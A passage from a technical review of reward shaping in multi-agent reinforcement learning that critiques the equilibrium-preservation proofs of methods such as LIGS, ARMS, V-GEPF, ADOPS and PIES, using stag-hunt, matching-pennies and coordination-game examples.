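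The closest later test is of ROSA. In *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with An Assistant Reward Agent*, Ma, Sima and colleagues (2024) introduce ReLara, which also pairs a learner with a program that learns which bonuses to give it. They compared ReLara with ROSA and five other methods on ten control tasks, in which simulated ants, humanoids and robot arms receive a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, and report that ReLara performed best overall. All ten tasks have a single agent, so the comparison shows little about how well LIGS would work with a team of agents.

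ReLara's reward agent observes the state and the learner's action and outputs a bonus within a fixed range. This bonus is multiplied by a weight β of at most 1 and added to the environment's reward. No switch turns the bonuses on or off, and they are never subtracted later. Early in training the bonuses are random, which Ma and colleagues consider useful because it pushes the learner to try different actions.

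They argue that the learner will still pursue the original task because the reward agent is trained only on the environment's reward. This training discourages harmful bonuses but doesn't rule them out. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.5 at every step is worth up to 50, so a learner could do better by collecting it indefinitely than by finishing a task with a reward of 1. The reward agent would then receive no reward and should learn to stop giving the bonus, but this depends on how well it learns. A correct implementation of LIGS would prevent this problem however badly the Generator learned.

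Ma and colleagues are more explicit than Mguni and colleagues about how a bonus can affect later behaviour. In their model, the reward agent's state includes the learner's current policy parameters, and each bonus changes those parameters. The reward agent can't observe the parameters, so it has to infer them from the learner's actions. Ma and colleagues don't prove that the reward agent and the learner converge when they learn together. With several learners, the reward agent would have to infer how all of their policies were changing at once.

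## The proof by contradiction through a potential-like function

When the bonuses in LIGS cancel, every joint policy earns the same return with or without them, so the agents' equilibria stay the same. Mguni and colleagues use a less direct proof. They treat the Generator as another player and look for a single function that rises whenever any player gains by changing its own policy. They then argue by contradiction that a joint policy that maximises this function is an equilibrium. This argument is standard for games with a game potential, but it doesn't support everything they conclude from it.

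### Game potentials

A game potential is a single function P whose change equals the gain of any agent that alone changes its behaviour. In a one-shot game, this means

Rᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − Rᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = P(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − P(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

P has no index i, so the same function must match every agent's gains. Monderer and Shapley introduced the idea in 1996. The stag hunt has the following game potential.

| This hunter's choice | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
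|---|---|---|
| Stag | 1 | 0 |
| Hare | 0 | 3 |

When both hunters hunt stag, one who switches to hare gets 3 instead of 4, and the potential also falls by 1. When both hunt hare, one who switches to stag gets 0 instead of 3, and the potential falls by 3. The potential is highest when both hunt hare, although both would get more by hunting stag, because it reflects only what a hunter gains or loses by switching alone.

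Subtracting the potential from a hunter's payoff leaves 3 if the partner hunts stag and 0 if the partner hunts hare, whatever the hunter does. In general, each payoff equals the potential plus a term that depends only on the others' actions (Yildiz, *Potential Games*, 2024). A game with a game potential is therefore a common-payoff game with a harmless bonus added for each agent. Tewolde cites a broader version from Morris and Ui, which also allows a separate positive multiplier for each agent's payoffs. The games with such a "weighted" potential are exactly the positive affine transformations of common-payoff games.

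Papers often use Φ for both state potentials and game potentials, which are different functions. The designer chooses a state potential, which can assign any number to each non-final state, and computes bonuses from it. A game potential assigns numbers to joint actions or joint policies, and the game's payoffs determine it up to a constant. Many games have no game potential, but a designer can choose state potentials for any Markov game.

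### Markov potential games

Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, extend the definition to games with several states. They replace actions with policies and payoffs with returns. A Markov potential game has a function P such that

Vᵢ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = P(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − P(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

for every agent, every starting state and all policies. Common-payoff games always qualify, because the shared return can serve as P. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (2022) describes them as an important subclass, and they are the only games that the LIGS theory covers.

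A game can have a potential in every state without being a Markov potential game. An example from Leonardos and colleagues has two states, red and blue. One player gets 2 per step in the red state, and the other gets 2 per step in the blue state. Each player picks 0 or 1 at each step, and the game changes state only if their numbers differ. The rewards within a state don't depend on the players' actions, so any constant is a game potential for that state.

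But each player wants to spend time in its own state. In the red state, one player wants the numbers to match and the other wants them to differ. If either player's choice is predictable, the other can exploit it, so the game has no deterministic equilibrium. Leonardos and colleagues prove that every Markov potential game has one, so this game isn't a Markov potential game. The bonus for the partner's hare caused the same problem in the forest and the meadow, because a reward that a hunter couldn't influence within a state still gave the hunter a reason to choose that state.

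If each state has a game potential and the agents' actions don't affect the next state, the whole game is a Markov potential game. A Markov potential game can also contain states in which the players' immediate rewards are directly opposed. For example, each player might receive the other's reward one step later, scaled up to offset discounting, so that both earn the same total.

### Mguni and colleagues' argument

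The potential-like function in the LIGS paper is the team's expected return from the environment:

B(s; π, g) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) | s₀ = s ],

where g is the Generator's policy. In Proposition 3, Mguni and colleagues show that an agent's gain from changing its policy equals the change in B. This follows from two premises, that the agents share the reward R and that the bonuses sum to zero. Each agent's return with bonuses is then simply B.

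The proof also requires the Generator's gains to equal changes in B. It therefore drops the novelty term, on the assumption that it fades as the agents revisit the same states, and treats the cost of activating bonuses as a constant K. The Generator's return is then B − K.

According to Proposition 4, any combination of policies that maximises B is an equilibrium of the game that includes the Generator. The proof has four steps:

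1. Suppose that (π, g) maximises B but is not an equilibrium.
2. Some player can then gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs.
3. By Proposition 3, this change raises B by the same amount.
4. But B was already at its maximum, which is a contradiction.

*Reinforcement Learning* states the same result for Markov potential games in general. *Independent and Decentralized Learning in Markov Potential Games* (2022) specifies that the joint policy must maximise the potential from every state, because its definition of equilibrium must hold from every state.

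A common-payoff game with finitely many states and actions always has such a joint policy. A planner that chose every agent's actions would face an ordinary Markov decision process, which has a deterministic optimal policy. Each agent can carry out its own part of that policy. So if the premises hold, Proposition 4 shows that at least one equilibrium exists. Mguni and colleagues use the proposition this way in Theorem 1, where they argue that dynamic programming can find an equilibrium of the game with the Generator.

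### Equilibria that don't maximise the return

Proposition 4 doesn't imply the converse, that every equilibrium maximises B. In the following common-payoff game, two agents each go left or right, and the table shows the reward both receive.

| | Other agent goes left | Other agent goes right |
|---|---|---|
| This agent goes left | 10 | 0 |
| This agent goes right | 0 | 5 |

B is highest when both agents go left, and this is an equilibrium, as Proposition 4 implies. But both going right is also an equilibrium, because an agent that switches to left alone reduces the reward from 5 to 0. In a third equilibrium, each agent goes left with probability 1/3, which makes left and right each worth 10/3 on average. So two of the game's three equilibria don't maximise B.

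This counts against Corollary 1, where Mguni and colleagues conclude that the agents' policies at any "stable point" are "a solution" to the original team problem. They define a stable point as a Markov perfect equilibrium. If both agents go right and the Generator never activates the bonuses, no player can gain by changing its policy alone. These policies are therefore a stable point, but the team earns only half of what it could.

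The corollary holds if "a solution" means any equilibrium of the original game. Going right together then counts as a solution, so the corollary doesn't show that the team performs well. But elsewhere Mguni and colleagues say that LIGS preserves the optimal joint policy, which suggests that by "a solution" they mean an optimal joint policy.

Devlin and Kudenko's coordination game shows the same gap in a game with several states. A match earns 10, a mismatch −10 and the safe route 9. Suppose both agents would choose uniformly at random if they reached the coordination state. They would earn 0 there on average, and neither could improve this by changing only its own choice. The first agent therefore does best to take the safe route. These strategies form a Markov perfect equilibrium worth 9, although the best joint policy earns 10.

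Proposition 4 also doesn't show that a game has the same equilibria with bonuses as without them. In the team version of the stag hunt, a bonus of 3.5 for splitting up removed the hare equilibrium but left the stag pair as the best joint policy. That policy is an equilibrium with and without the bonus, as the proposition requires.

The dynamic-programming update in Theorem 1 picks the best joint action, as a central planner would. Independent learners pick only their own actions, so the theorem doesn't show that they will find the maximum of B. *Independent and Decentralized Learning in Markov Potential Games* similarly says that tools for finding the global maximum require a model of the game and central coordination.

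A game potential does help independent learners in another way. Leonardos and colleagues study agents that each adjust their policy in the direction that most increases their own return. In a Markov potential game, these adjustments together follow the direction that most increases the potential. The agents therefore reach an ε-approximate equilibrium after a number of updates proportional to 1/ε², or 1/ε⁶ if they estimate the direction from samples.

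But this process can stop at an equilibrium below the maximum. Suppose both agents in the left-right game start by going left 30% of the time. Left is then worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 to each agent and right is worth 0.7 × 5 = 3.5. Both agents shift towards going right, and each ends up with 5 instead of 10.

### Why the activation cost isn't a constant

The step from the Generator's return to B − K has a separate problem. Mguni and colleagues assume that the Generator activates the bonuses a finite number of times, K, and then treat K as a constant. But K depends on the Generator's policy, and is 0 if the Generator never activates them. If K were the same for every policy, the cost could not serve its purpose of discouraging unnecessary activations.

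The total discounted cost also depends on when the activations occur. With γ = 0.9 and a cost of 1 per activation, activations at steps 0, 10 and 20 have a total discounted cost of 1 + 0.35 + 0.12 = 1.47. The proofs instead subtract K in one place and K/(1 − γ) in another, which would be 3 and 30 in this example.

Proposition 4 is false as stated if the cost varies. Suppose both agents go left and the Generator activates the bonuses once, at a cost of 1. B is at its maximum of 10, but the Generator would gain 1 by leaving the bonuses off. These policies therefore maximise B but are not an equilibrium.

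The same reasoning applies to any joint policy π. While the agents' policies are fixed, activating the bonuses costs the Generator something and gains it nothing, so its best response is never to activate them. In every equilibrium of the full game, the Generator is therefore inactive. (This assumes, as the paper does, that the agents' policies depend only on the state. If the agents could see whether the bonuses were on, they might use this as a signal.)

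Part of Proposition 4 still holds. A joint policy that maximises the team's return from every state is an equilibrium when combined with a Generator that never activates the bonuses, because the agents can't raise the return and the Generator can't lower its cost. But this equilibrium doesn't describe how LIGS helps, because the Generator can be useful only while the agents' policies are still changing.

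### Does the Generator raise returns?

In Theorem 2, Mguni and colleagues conclude that each agent's expected return is at least as high with the Generator as without it. They again argue by contradiction, reasoning that if the bonuses lowered an agent's return at an equilibrium, switching off the Generator would raise it, and the original policies could not have been an equilibrium.

Whether the proof works depends on what the agents do when the Generator is off. If they keep the same policies, their returns don't change, because the bonuses sum to zero. The theorem is true in that case, but it doesn't show any improvement. The highest return available to the team is also the same with and without the Generator.

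If the agents learn different policies without the Generator, the proof no longer reaches a contradiction. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing policy alone, but here several players may have changed theirs. In the left-right game, the agents might learn to go left without the Generator and right with it. Their return would fall from 10 to 5, although both outcomes are equilibria when the Generator is inactive.

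A more promising argument would treat the whole training run as the Generator's decision problem. Ma and colleagues move toward this by including the learner's policy parameters in the reward agent's state. The Generator could then choose never to activate the bonuses, which would give the team the return it would have earned on its own. If the Generator made the best choice for the whole run, and its objective included only the team's return and the activation costs, the team's return could not be lower than that.

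This argument wouldn't fully apply to LIGS, because the Generator also receives a reward for novelty, so it might increase exploration even when that lowers the team return. The Generator also has to learn during the same run, so its choices may be far from optimal. The foraging and StarCraft results are therefore better evidence than Theorem 2 that LIGS can raise returns.

### A proof that needs no game potential

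A different proof by contradiction does show that potential-based bonuses leave the Nash equilibria unchanged. It uses only the fact that such a bonus changes agent i's return by the same amount, −Φᵢ(s₀), under every joint policy.

Suppose π is an equilibrium without the bonuses but not with them. Then some agent i can gain, in the game with bonuses, by switching to another policy πᵢ′:

Vᵢ(s₀; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φᵢ(s₀) > Vᵢ(s₀; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Φᵢ(s₀).

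Adding Φᵢ(s₀) to both sides gives

Vᵢ(s₀; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) > Vᵢ(s₀; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ).

The switch would therefore also have been profitable without the bonuses, which contradicts the assumption that π was an equilibrium. The same argument in reverse shows that every equilibrium with the bonuses is also an equilibrium without them, so the Nash equilibria are the same with and without the bonuses.

Devlin and Kudenko state this directly as an equivalence between the two inequalities. The proof doesn't require the agents to share a reward, because it compares each agent's return only with what that agent would get by changing its policy. It also covers equilibria that do not maximise a joint objective, such as the one in which both agents go right.

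As in the no-influence test, the change in agent i's return may depend on the other agents' policies, because both sides of the inequality have the same π₋ᵢ.

In LIGS, the change is zero if the bonuses cancel correctly. This gives a short proof of the weaker reading of Corollary 1, and the proof also works when the agents have separate rewards.

### Matching pennies and the prisoner's dilemma

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One player, the matcher, wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 to the other if they differ. Suppose both show heads. The other player gains 2 by switching to tails. The matcher then gains 2 by switching to tails, the other player gains 2 by switching back to heads, and the matcher gains 2 by switching back to heads. After these four switches, both players show heads again.

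A game potential would have to rise by 2 at every switch, for a total of 8, and still end at its original value. No function can do this, so the game has no game potential and the argument through Proposition 4 doesn't apply. Multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive number doesn't help, because every switch would still be a gain.

The constant-shift proof works here. Suppose a potential-based bonus lowers the matcher's return by 5. The matcher then gets −4 for a match and −6 for a mismatch, so a match is still better by 2. The only equilibrium is still for each player to show heads half the time.

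Using the sum of the agents' returns as B does not rescue Mguni and colleagues' argument when agents have separate rewards. In matching pennies, this sum is always 0, so every joint policy maximises it, including those that are not equilibria. The prisoner's dilemma has a game potential, but the sum of the payoffs falls as the potential rises.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Sum of payoffs | Game potential |
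|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 and 2 | 4 | 0 |
| One defects | 3 and 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Both defect | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |

A player who switches from cooperating to defecting always gains 1, and the game potential also rises by 1, but the sum of the payoffs falls by 1 because the other player loses 2. The third step of the proof therefore fails if B is the sum of the payoffs. That sum is highest when both players cooperate, which is not an equilibrium, while the game potential is highest at mutual defection, the only equilibrium.

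Yildiz gives the same game potential for a version in which each player gets 5 if both cooperate and a lone defector gets 6. That version differs from the one in the table only by giving each player an extra 3 whenever the other cooperates. This raises the total for mutual cooperation from 4 to 10 but doesn't change what either player gains by defecting.

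## Bonuses learned from rankings, images and exploration signals

Under the no-influence test, a bonus from any source leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged if no agent can change the expected total of its own bonuses over an episode. Researchers have derived bonuses from rankings of the agents' own attempts, from models that evaluate images of the game, and from measures of novelty. Rewards learned from rankings don't pass this test, so their guarantee requires a different argument.

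### Learning a reward from a ranking

In May 2026, Abboud and Gal introduced ARMS (Automatic Reward-shaping in Multi-agent Systems), which replaces the environment's reward with a learned one. This has the same effect as adding a bonus equal to the learned reward minus the original. The learned reward should arrive more often than the original but rank trajectories (the sequences of states and actions in episodes) in the same order.

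The idea comes from *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021), by Memarian and colleagues. They proved that for a single agent in a deterministic environment, two rewards that rank all trajectories the same way have the same optimal policies. In such an environment, a policy that doesn't randomise produces one trajectory from a given start, so the best policy is the one whose trajectory ranks first, regardless of the margin.

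ARMS alternates between two phases. In the first, the agents learn from the current version of the learned reward, using any standard algorithm, while the program stores segments of their trajectories. In the second, the program draws pairs of segments and checks in which one an agent earned more from the environment. It then trains a neural network to give that segment the higher total. If the network's totals for two segments are x and y, it predicts that the first is better with probability

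eˣ / (eˣ + eʸ).

Totals of 2 and 1, for example, give a probability of 73%. As written, the paper's formulas train the network to prefer the worse segment, presumably because of a notation error. All agents share one reward network, which takes only an agent's own observation and action as input. The agents also share one policy network, so they aren't fully independent learners.

### Why a ranking isn't enough against opponents who randomise

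Abboud and Gal extend the theorem to several agents by fixing the policies of all but one. The remaining agent faces a single-agent problem, so a reward that ranks its trajectories in the same order as the original reward preserves its best responses. Their corollary is that the Nash equilibria stay the same if this holds for every agent.

The paper assumes a deterministic environment, but its definition of a policy allows agents to randomise. If an opponent randomises, the environment is no longer deterministic for the agent, and the single-agent theorem doesn't apply. The corollary therefore covers only pure equilibria. The theorem also doesn't apply if the starting position is random and the agent can't observe it.

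A zero-sum game shows how it fails for the others. The table gives the row player's payoffs.

| Row player's choice | Column player plays left | Column player plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 1 |

This game has no pure equilibrium, because at every pair of pure strategies one player gains by switching. If the column player plays left with probability q, the row player expects 3q from top and 1 − q from bottom. These are equal at q = 1/4, so the column player plays left a quarter of the time in the only equilibrium. By a similar calculation, the row player plays top a quarter of the time.

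Squaring the row player's payoffs gives 9, 0, 0 and 1, which keeps the ranking of the four outcomes. Each game has a single equilibrium, but squaring the payoffs changes it. The row player is now indifferent when 9q = 1 − q, so q, the column player's probability of playing left, falls to 1/10. The row player's probabilities stay the same because they depend on the column player's payoffs.

This could hurt a column player who learned against the squared payoffs. In the original game, the row player can average only 0.75 against the equilibrium strategy, but 0.9 against a column player who plays left a tenth of the time.

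A ranking shows which outcome is better but not by how much, and an agent facing a randomising opponent needs to know both. Squaring rewards isn't a positive affine transformation, so Tewolde's theorem implies that it changes the Nash equilibria of some games.

Even for pure equilibria, the learned reward must rank every relevant pair of trajectories correctly. Training encourages correct rankings only on the pairs the program samples, and doesn't guarantee them even there. If the network ranks hunting hare just above hunting stag with a partner, the stag equilibrium disappears. A tiny error in the learned reward can cause this, even though the environment's reward may differ greatly between the two trajectories.

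### Pathfinding with up to 32 agents

Abboud and Gal tested ARMS on a 20 × 20 grid in which obstacles filled 30% of the cells. Each agent had to reach a goal without colliding with the others, and then received a new goal. A planning program marked a route for each agent, and the agent received a reward of 0.01 for each marked cell it entered. To make the rewards sparse, the researchers delivered them only every 10, 20 or 30 steps.

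The table compares ARMS with the delayed reward alone and with potential-based shaping. It gives the average cumulative reward over ten seeds for agents trained with independent PPO.

| Agents | Delay in steps | No bonus | Potential-based | ARMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 | 1,115 | 1,414 | 2,117 |
| 16 | 10 | 1,619 | 1,601 | 2,249 |
| 16 | 20 | 1,213 | 1,307 | 2,156 |
| 16 | 30 | 763 | 905 | 1,800 |
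| 32 | 20 | 1,023 | 1,077 | 2,072 |

Without a delay, ARMS had no advantage. When used with MAPPO, it helped most at 16 or 32 agents. The potential-based bonus was a fairly weak baseline because it measured distance to the goal as if there were no obstacles. The remaining length of the marked route would probably have been a better potential.

But the ARMS agents in these runs rarely reached their goals. With 8 or 16 independent PPO learners, the whole team reached about 0.002 goals per step, or about one goal every two 256-step episodes. Agents could collect a reward on every second step by moving back and forth over a marked cell.

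Abboud and Gal attribute this to a feedback loop. Early in training, agents block one another and repeat the same few movements. The reward network then trains mostly on these movements and learns little about the alternatives, so its rewards don't encourage the agents to try anything else. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, researchers have not yet settled how the speed at which a bonus adapts affects a learner's stability.

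Raising the exploration coefficient from 0.023 to 0.35 helped teams of 8, 16 and 32 independent PPO learners, which then reached about 9, 8 and 30 goals per episode. With MAPPO, the team of 8 still reached only about one. The paper gives these figures only for ARMS, so we can't tell whether ARMS reached more goals than the other methods.

There is better evidence that ARMS improved coordination. On 50 new maps, teams of 32 independent PPO learners trained with more exploration had 4.3 collisions per step with ARMS, 6.6 with potential-based shaping and 7.8 without a bonus. The ARMS teams also generally collected rewards faster, so they weren't avoiding collisions merely by standing still.

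The rankings were rough. Each segment lasted 16 steps, so if segments started at random times, a fifth of them contained no payment at a delay of 20 steps, and almost half contained none at 30. A payment early in a segment mostly rewarded steps taken before the segment began. In an example from the paper, the learned rewards add up to 0.20 on a short path to the goal and 0.22 on a longer one, so they don't support the caption's claim that shorter paths earn more. The example doesn't prove that the network ranks whole episodes wrongly, because an agent on the short path has more time left to pursue its next goal.

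None of these experiments tests the corollary. The trained policies randomise, and Abboud and Gal don't compare the game's equilibria under the two rewards.

### Potentials from pictures of the game

Vision-language models can score how well a picture matches a sentence. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use such scores as state potentials for a simulated soccer team. Their method, V-GEPF, draws the players and the ball on a pitch. A model called CLIP then compares the drawing with an instruction such as "The blue team is performing a coordinated attack." The similarity score is the potential Φ(s), and the team receives the bonus

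ρ[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)],

where ρ is a fixed weight.

The guarantee holds even if CLIP gives a useless formation a high score, because the final potential is 0 and so the bonuses cancel. The paper's proof for several agents applies Devlin and Kudenko's argument to this potential.

Using the scores directly as bonuses would carry the same risk as ReLara's bonuses, which are never subtracted later. With the paper's discount factor of 0.995, holding a pose with a CLIP score of 0.3 would earn up to 60 in discounted reward, while a goal earns 1.

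A second, larger model watches a replay after every 50 rounds of training and chooses the next instruction from a list of seven. Changing the instruction is safe between episodes. In the printed algorithm, however, the change depends on the step count within an episode, which would break the cancellation if taken literally.

The researchers trained teams of 11 players against a scripted opponent, rewarding only goals. Against an easy opponent, most of the rival methods learned faster than V-GEPF but ended with lower win rates. Against a hard one, MAPPO and two other rivals stopped improving after about 15 million of the 28 million steps, while V-GEPF reached a higher win rate. One of these rivals also used a potential, based on how likely a team is to score from each part of the pitch, which the researchers calculated from 2018 World Cup data. But its weight was 0.02, compared with 0.5 for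 V-GEPF, and the researchers report tuning the weight only for V-GEPF, so the pictures alone may not explain the difference.

A bonus that preserves the equilibria can still hinder learning if its weight is poorly chosen. Any weight ρ preserves them, because ρΦ is also a state potential. Yet a weight of 1 led to a low win rate, and 0.1 did worse than 0.5. The researchers explain that at a weight of 1 the bonus drowned out the reward for goals. This can be true of what the players learn from individual steps, but not of the total over an episode, where the bonuses cancel.

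### Exploration bonuses that the agent pays back

Exploration bonuses usually fail the test, because an agent can collect more of them by seeking out novelty. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, make such bonuses safe by taking them all back at the end of the episode. They expand on a method from an earlier paper, *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*. If the last step is T, the final bonus is

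F_T′ = −[F₀/γᵀ + F₁/γᵀ⁻¹ + … + F_T₋₁/γ].

For example, let γ = 0.9 and suppose an agent receives a bonus of 1 at each of the first three steps. These are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 in total. At the fourth and last step, the agent loses 3.72, which is also worth 2.71 after discounting.

Forbes and colleagues prove only that this conversion preserves a single agent's optimal policies. They list the method in a table as suitable for several agents but give no separate proof. The multi-agent case follows from the constant-shift argument, because each agent's bonuses add up to zero on every path.

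The single-agent proof also requires that a bonus not depend on the agent's later actions. This excludes, for example, "empowerment" bonuses, which reward an agent for its influence over what happens next. The assumption supports claims about the best action in the middle of an episode, but Nash equilibria judged from the starting state stay unchanged as long as the bonuses total zero.

The designer can also cancel each bonus sooner. If the cancellation comes one step after the bonus, the agent receives Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁/γ, the form LIGS uses. But here the last step adds no new bonus and only subtracts F_T₋₁/γ, so no bonus is left uncancelled.

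Forbes and colleagues tested several delays between giving a bonus and cancelling it. In their task, one agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The exploration bonus was larger for places the agent had visited less often in that episode. In the version with the largest bonus and a discount factor of 0.995, an agent without bonuses never learned the task. With ordinary exploration bonuses, it learned to reach the goal but took longer than necessary, 62 steps on average. Cancelling each bonus ten steps later reduced this to 38.

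Subtracting all the bonuses at the end of the episode worked less well. The agent took 51 steps, and it learned the task only if the program first subtracted the average bonus from each bonus. Without that adjustment, the bonuses were always positive until the final penalty. This can teach an agent early in training that states near the end of an episode are bad, even when one of them is the goal.

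The penalty also grows exponentially with episode length. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, a 2025 paper by Forbes and others, tests the method on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where episodes can last 4,500 steps. At a discount factor of 0.99, offsetting a bonus of 1 from the first step would require a penalty of more than 10¹⁹ at the last. The agents learned to stand still and never scored a point. Agents whose bonuses were offset after one step avoided such huge penalties, but they still scored less than agents with the ordinary exploration bonus.

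### Correcting a bonus only when it would mislead

The 2025 paper therefore proposes a different method, ADOPS, which doesn't make the bonuses cancel. It separately estimates how much reward the agent can expect from the environment and from the bonuses. If an action is worse than the current policy in environment rewards but its bonus would make it look as good or better, ADOPS lowers the bonus until the action looks just worse again. If an action is at least as good as the current policy but would look worse once bonuses are counted, ADOPS raises its bonus until it looks at least as good.

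The bonus of 2 for hunting hare removed the stag equilibrium. When both hunters hunt stag, ADOPS cuts this bonus to just under 1, so switching to hare earns just under 4 and the stag pair remains an equilibrium. When both hunt hare, the bonus doesn't need to change because hare is already the better choice.

This shows that the correction can preserve an equilibrium, but the paper's proof covers only one agent. It assumes exact value estimates and a learner that doesn't settle on a policy that a slight change would improve. With several agents, the right correction also depends on what the other agents do.

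Suppose a hunter's partner hunts stag half the time. Stag is then worth 2 and hare 3, so the hunter chooses hare and keeps its full bonus of 2. If the partner starts hunting stag nine times in ten, stag becomes worth 3.6. With outdated estimates, the program doesn't change the bonus, and hare still looks better, at 5 with the bonus included. With exact estimates, the program adds 1.4 to stag, which only makes the two equal. The hunter must then try stag often enough for the program to start cutting the bonus for hare. The single-agent proof assumes that the learner will eventually make this switch, but by then the partner's behavior may have changed again.

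On Montezuma's Revenge, the most successful version of ADOPS phased in its corrections because the value estimates were poor early in training. Over 20 runs, it scored significantly higher than the ordinary exploration bonus (p = 0.038). The paper doesn't test ADOPS with several agents.

### Advice that fades out

Another way to make arbitrary bonuses safe is to stop using them before training ends. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, developed such a method after finding the flaw in the 2015 conversion. That conversion's proof accounted for the potential only at the first step. At every later step, the agent's value estimates are off by the current potential Φₜ(s, a). Adding it back restores the guarantee, but in a small test the correction slowed learning even when the advice was good.

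Their own method, PIES, leaves the rewards alone. The agent learns one set of values from the environment's rewards and another from the advice, and chooses the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + ξA(s, a).

Here A(s, a) is the long-term value of following the advice. In the paper, this term has the opposite sign. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls to 0 in equal steps, one per episode.

On a grid of four cells, Behboudian and colleagues gave agents advice that led away from the goal. Agents using the 2015 conversion never settled on the shortest route, even with more exploration, whereas those using PIES did. With good advice, PIES also sped up learning on this grid, a larger grid and a pole-balancing task. But the researchers chose how quickly the advice faded based on its quality. On the small grid, bad advice faded over about 5 episodes and good advice over about 50. A designer who doesn't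 know how good the advice is can't make that choice in advance.

A bonus can also fade out too soon. In the Montezuma's Revenge experiments, the researchers applied the fading weight to the exploration bonus itself and reduced that weight to 0 halfway through training. The agents did well at first, but their scores fell quickly as the bonus ran out and never recovered.

PIES doesn't change the equilibria of a game with several agents, because it never changes anyone's rewards. But its other guarantee, that bad advice does no lasting harm, holds only for a single agent. Given enough time and exploration, that agent can unlearn the advice once it fades. If two hunters in a stag hunt follow advice to hunt hare until it fades, they may stay in the hare equilibrium.

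## Which equilibrium the agents reach, and what neutral bonuses cannot do

Potential-based bonuses are neutral, meaning that they leave the set of Nash equilibria unchanged. Like advice that fades out, they can still have a lasting effect, because what the agents try early in training can decide which equilibrium they reach.

### A fixed potential works like different starting estimates

In 2003, Wiewiora proved that a single agent learning with a fixed state potential behaves exactly like one that gets no bonus but starts from different Q-values. Devlin and Kudenko extended the proof to several independent learners.

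Take two versions of agent i. The first receives the bonus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) and starts from some table of estimates Q. The second gets no bonus, but each of its starting estimates is higher by Φ(s). Suppose both have the same experience and that, so far, the second agent's estimates are still exactly Φ(s) above the first's. Q-learning changes an estimate by the learning rate times an error. For the second agent, this error is

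r + γ max [Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

Φ(s′) is the same for every action in s′, so it can move outside the maximum:

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a).

This is the first agent's error, including the bonus, so both agents change their estimates by the same amount, and the gap stays at Φ(s) after every update.

Most learners choose an action by comparing the estimates within a state, so adding the same number to all of them doesn't affect the choice. The two versions therefore take each action with the same probability, and the other agents can't tell which one they are playing with. The group is as likely to reach any given joint policy with one version as with the other.

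The equivalence requires a potential that stays fixed during training and a table of estimates that the designer could fill in state by state. Setting individual estimates is hard with a neural network, which is one practical reason to use a bonus instead.

### How starting estimates pick an equilibrium

For a single Q-learner that explores enough, the starting estimates affect only how long it takes to find the best policy. With several learners, these estimates can also affect which policies the agents find.

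Suppose two hunters in the forest start with estimates of 0 for both animals. They always choose the animal with the higher estimate, break ties at random and use a learning rate of 0.5. Each episode ends after one hunt. If the forest has a potential of 5, each hunter loses 5 on leaving. Hunting stag together then earns −1, hunting hare −2 and hunting stag alone −5. The deduction is the same for both animals, so it does not favor either one, but it still changes the outcome.

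| First choices | No potential | Forest potential of 5 | Forest potential of −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stag (1 in 4) | Both settle on stag | Both settle on stag | Both settle on stag |
| Both hare (1 in 4) | Both settle on hare | Both settle on stag | Both settle on hare |
| One of each (1 in 2) | Both settle on hare | Both settle on hare | They stay split up |

If both agents start with hare and there is no potential, their estimate for hare rises to 1.5. Their estimate for stag stays at 0, so they never try it. With a potential of 5, the estimate for hare falls to −1, so both try stag next. The estimate for stag falls only to −0.5, so they keep choosing it. The potential raises the chance of ending in the stag equilibrium from 1/4 to 1/2.

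A potential of −5 adds 5 to every reward, so whatever a hunter tries first looks good. Half the pairs then split up and stay split, although splitting up isn't an equilibrium with or without the bonus. Occasional random choices would eventually get them out of this, but these hunters never explore.

### Good and bad potentials in the coordination game

Devlin and Kudenko measured the effect in their coordination game, in which a match earns 10, a mismatch −10 and the safe route 9. They trained each kind of pair 100 times, for 100,000 episodes. Without bonuses, the agents ended up matching 72% of the time.

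With helpful potentials (5 for the start, 10 for the coordination state and 15 for the state after a match), the agents matched 100% of the time. After 2,000 episodes, they were already more likely to match than the agents without bonuses ever became.

Moving the 15 to the state after a mismatch reduced matching to 0%. All the agents settled on the safe route rather than on mismatching. Mismatching brought an immediate bonus of 5 and matching an immediate deduction of 10, so the agents presumably mismatched often in early episodes, and the first agent learned to avoid the coordination state before the two had learned to match there.

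The misled agents also settled faster, after about 10,000 episodes instead of 29,000, so a designer who looked only at learning speed would have counted the bad potential as a success. The misled agents earned 9, while the agents without bonuses earned 9.72 on average if they took the safe route whenever they didn't match. The loss was small because the safe route is worth almost as much as a match, but in other games agents can get stuck in worse equilibria.

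### Soccer players and flag collectors

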